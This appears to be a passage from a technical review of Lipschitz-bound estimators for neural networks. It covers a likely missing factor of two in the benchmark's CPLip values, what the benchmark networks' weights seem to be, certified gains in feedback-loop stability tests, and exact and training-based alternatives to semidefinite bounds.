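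The losses are also measured against different references, some against LipSDP's bound and others only against a sampled lower bound. Some rows come from trained networks and others from networks with random weights, and the random-weight results need closer examination.

### CPLip and a missing factor of two

CPLip gives the tightest bounds in the ECLipsE benchmark, and Xu and Sivaranjani call it the most accurate method on smaller networks. It implements a formula from *Lipschitz certificates for layered network structures driven by averaged activation operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2020).

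The formula uses the fact that a neuron's output difference t lies between 0 and its input difference s. So t = ½s + ½r for some r with |r| ≤ |s|. With one hidden layer, the output difference is then ½W_2 W_1 Δx + ½W_2 r, where r is no longer than W_1 Δx, and

L ≤ ½(‖W_2 W_1‖ + ‖W_2‖·‖W_1‖).

Each further hidden layer doubles the number of terms. With three weight matrices, the bound is the average of four products:

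¼(‖W_3 W_2 W_1‖ + ‖W_3‖·‖W_2 W_1‖ + ‖W_3 W_2‖·‖W_1‖ + ‖W_3‖·‖W_2‖·‖W_1‖).

Each way of cutting the chain W_l ⋯ W_1 into consecutive pieces gives one product, so there are 2^(l−1) products, or 512 for 10 layers and 524,288 for 20. The running time at 20 neurons per layer rose accordingly, from 0.1 to 159 seconds. If it doubled with each further layer, 30 layers would take about 45 hours.

This exponential cost is avoidable. Let S_0 = 1 and let S_j be the sum of the products for the first j matrices. Grouping the cuts by where the last piece starts gives

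S_j = S_0‖W_j ⋯ W_1‖ + S_1‖W_j ⋯ W_2‖ + … + S_{j−1}‖W_j‖,

and the bound is S_l/2^(l−1). For 20 layers, this needs only 210 norms.

The formula also shows that the printed CPLip values cannot be right. With one hidden layer, the second term alone is half the product bound, so CPLip can never fall below that. All five printed values do:

| Neurons | Half the product bound | CPLip, printed | CPLip, doubled | LipSDP-Layer |
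| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.510 | 0.469 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 40 | 0.476 | 0.432 | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| 60 | 0.717 | 0.660 | 1.320 | 1.319 |
| 80 | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 100 | 0.523 | 0.483 | 0.966 | 0.965 |

All 18 CPLip values in the benchmark are half the corresponding LipSDP-Layer values, with differences of at most about 0.2% beyond rounding. This suggests a missing factor of two, possibly from dividing by 2^l instead of 2^(l−1), as if the linear output layer also had an activation. That is an inference from the table, and the mistake could be elsewhere. With the factor restored, CPLip is about as tight as LipSDP-Layer, and LipSDP-Neuron gives the tightest bounds in the benchmark.

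### What the benchmark networks seem to be

The doubled values also give an estimate of ‖W_2 W_1‖ for the five networks with one hidden layer, since it is the only unknown in the formula. The estimates are 0.856, 0.776, 1.207, 0.737 and 0.886. LipSDP-Neuron's bounds on the same networks are 0.856, 0.775, 1.207, 0.737 and 0.884. Like the version with coupled multipliers, LipSDP-Neuron can never return less than ‖W_2 W_1‖, and on these networks it apparently returns exactly that value.

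At 100 neurons, the estimate is 85% of the product bound, which is higher than one would expect from the normally distributed weights that Xu and Sivaranjani describe. If those weights had mean zero, positive and negative paths would largely cancel in W_2 W_1, and ‖W_2 W_1‖ would typically be about a sixth of the product bound.

Weights that are all positive would explain the match. For weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a rough calculation gives a normalized value of 0.38 for 50 layers of 20 neurons, compared with 0.379 in the benchmark (LipSDP-Neuron). For 50 layers of 100 neurons, it gives 0.71, compared with 0.716 (ECLipsE). The code that generated the networks would show whether the weights are all positive.

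If the weights are positive, every neuron can be active at once, the network is linear where they all are, and LipSDP-Neuron's bound equals the true Lipschitz constant. ECLipsE's loss of about 1% would then have been measured on networks in which no two paths cancel. Later tests by the same authors on other random networks, where ECLipsE lost far more, may be the better guide to networks whose weights have mixed signs.

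ECLipsE-GC probably also benefits, since taking row sums of absolute values loses nothing if all the entries are positive. That would explain why it gave the tightest bounds of the formulas on these networks but was looser than ECLipsE-Fast on three of four trained classifiers.

### Three kinds of network

For a shallow, wide network, the main choice is how to formulate the program. With one hidden layer, the unit-vector form of the relaxation is the natural first choice because it gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron in far less time. With two or three hidden layers and up to about 1,000 neurons in total, LipSDP-Neuron still finishes in minutes, and LipDiff came close to its bound in less time. For changes measured in the maximum norm, GeoLIP is the better choice for dense networks and LiPopt for heavily pruned ones.

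For a deep, narrow network, the full program is feasible up to roughly 2,000 or 3,000 hidden neurons, so there is little reason to accept a looser bound below that size. For larger networks, it makes sense to run both ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron on pieces of the network. ECLipsE was slightly tighter on the benchmark, but on the later random networks, LipSDP-Neuron on 10-layer pieces often gave a bound less than half of ECLipsE's. With thousands of layers, only the closed-form rules remain practical. They are fast enough that a user can try them all and keep the smallest bound.

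LipDiff has the best record on image classifiers, and its bound for a CIFAR-10 network was less than half the product bound. It should start from the closed-form point and finish with a verified value. GLipSDP is worth trying when the network has few channels. The AlexNet figure remains an estimate, and large residual networks and transformers appear to have no semidefinite bound.

In all three cases the product bound, with and without rescaling, takes little extra time and is worth including in the comparison.

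### What a tighter bound buys in a feedback loop

A Lipschitz bound is often an input to another proof, and a small loss can grow there. Suppose a controlled system follows

x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + f(x_k) + d_k,

where f is the network and d_k a disturbance. The difference between two runs shrinks by at least the factor 0.5 + L per step, so the gain from disturbance to state is at most 1/(0.5 − L). A bound of 0.3 on L certifies a gain of 5, a bound of 0.4 certifies 10, and a bound of 0.5 certifies nothing.

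The September 2026 feedback study by Wang and colleagues compares three tests of this kind for systems with an additional uncertain component. The full test puts the plant (the system under control) and the slope inequality of every neuron into one SDP. The small-gain test replaces the network with its Lipschitz bound, as in the example above, so it stays small at any depth but discards information about which directions the network amplifies.

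Their new, reduced test lies in between. It runs a Lipschitz estimator on all layers but the last and keeps the resulting matrix M_i, which describes the possible differences entering the last layer. It then optimizes the last layer's multipliers together with the plant. A tighter estimator gives a larger M_i, and so a smaller set of possible differences, which makes the final condition easier to satisfy. The procedure can also replace the starting matrix M_0 = I with one that weights the input directions to suit the plant, then rerun the estimator, for up to ten rounds.

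The table gives the certified gains for one synthetic system with 50 neurons per layer and for a spacecraft docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

| Estimator | 60 layers, small-gain | 60 layers, reduced | 5,000 layers, reduced | Docking, small-gain | Docking, reduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EP-LipSDP | 7.14 | 6.46 | out of memory | 1.79 | 1.23 |
| ECLipsE | 7.39 | 6.55 | over 1 hour | 1.96 | 1.38 |
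| ECLipsE-GC | 8.11 | 7.03 | 6.92 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | 9.05 | 7.67 | 7.98 | 2.01 | 1.45 |
| ECLipsE-SN | 9.16 | 7.71 | 8.52 | 2.10 | 1.48 |

The full test certified 6.41 and 1.15, so the reduced test with EP-LipSDP came within 1% of it on the first system and within 7% on the second. But the full test and a version that uses chordal sparsity both ran out of memory at 80 layers (4,000 neurons) on a laptop with 16 GB.

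How a Lipschitz estimate is used can matter more than how tight it is. For the docking controller, the certified gain was lower with the loosest estimator in the reduced test (1.48) than with the tightest in the small-gain test (1.79). The estimator still matters, since switching from EP-LipSDP to ECLipsE-SN at 60 layers raised the certified gain by 28% in the small-gain test and 19% in the reduced test.

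Wang and colleagues give running times only in a plot, for networks with 20 to 120 layers of 20 neurons. The reduced and small-gain tests took similar times. The plotted times cover a single check at the final gain and exclude the search over trial values.

For the small-gain test, a valid bound matters even more than a tight one. If an estimate is too low by a factor of two, as CPLip's printed values appear to be, the test could certify an unstable loop.

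### How far is LipSDP itself from the true constant?

Most losses above are measured against LipSDP-Neuron, which is itself only an upper bound. On the MNIST classifiers with 8 and 16 hidden neurons, it came within 0.1% of the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns. For larger networks, the available checks are mostly sampled lower bounds, which are far below the upper bounds.

Exact methods could narrow those gaps on networks of intermediate size. *ExLipBaB* (2026) handles networks with piecewise linear activations. Such a network divides the input region into polyhedra and is affine on each. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the matrices of these affine pieces. To avoid listing all the polyhedra, the algorithm keeps a set of subregions with an upper bound for each, repeatedly splits the one with the largest upper bound, and tracks the best lower and upper bounds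 on the constant. The number of subregions can still grow exponentially.

Kuang and colleagues argue that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Their paper carries some weight because Xu and Sivaranjani, who developed ECLipsE, are among its authors. One of their examples is

z = φ(−1000φ(1000x)).

The outer neuron can never be active, so z is always zero. The product bound is one million, and LipSDP's is no smaller because its constraints allow both neurons to be active at once.

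The loss from ignoring biases, which the example g showed for two neurons, grows with the width. Take d neurons, with d even, that enter the output with alternating signs:

f(x) = −φ(x + b_1) + φ(x + b_2) − … + φ(x + b_d).

With equal biases, everything cancels and L = 0, but a method that ignores biases must assume the worst ones.

A search can recover some of this information. Kuang and colleagues cite an October 2026 proposal by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*, which runs an SDP inside an exponential-time algorithm to reduce such losses. The example with equal biases shows why searching can help in principle. Splitting the input line at the common kink makes every neuron inactive on one side and active on the other, and an SDP given these slopes returns 0 on both sides. But when many neurons switch at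 different places, the number of regions can double with each additional neuron.

Kuang and colleagues instead propose training networks for which the product bound is already tight. They replace each activation with the pair (cos x, sin x). Its derivative, (−sin x, cos x), has length 1 everywhere, so no neuron is inactive. Trigonometric identities turn biases into ordinary weights. They add the product bound to the training loss, with a penalty that rises whenever the bound exceeds its target.

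They compared this with other ways of training MNIST classifiers under ten limits on L, from 10 to 100. Their method reached the lowest training loss at seven of the ten. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, so the differences in loss hardly affected the classifiers' decisions. Their method had a clearer advantage in networks that compress and reconstruct images with L at most 1 in a learned norm. Its training error was 12% to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard linear method, while the competing networks did about as well as PCA or worse.

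This is a good argument for designing networks differently, but a weaker one against using semidefinite bounds on existing networks, since someone who must certify a trained ReLU controller cannot change its activations. The bias objection applies at least as strongly to the product bound, which is never tighter than LipSDP. In the example with d neurons, the product bound is d and LipSDP gives d/2. The true constant is d/2 when the biases alternate between 1 and −1, so LipSDP's bound is exact for the worst biases.

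The MNIST results further support the semidefinite approach. Kuang and colleagues also applied their training method to ordinary ReLU networks and compared them with Sandwich, an architecture that satisfies LipSDP's constraint by construction. Sandwich had lower training loss at the seven smallest Lipschitz limits, by a factor of 7.5 at L = 10. The ReLU networks with the penalized product bound had slightly lower loss only at the three largest limits.
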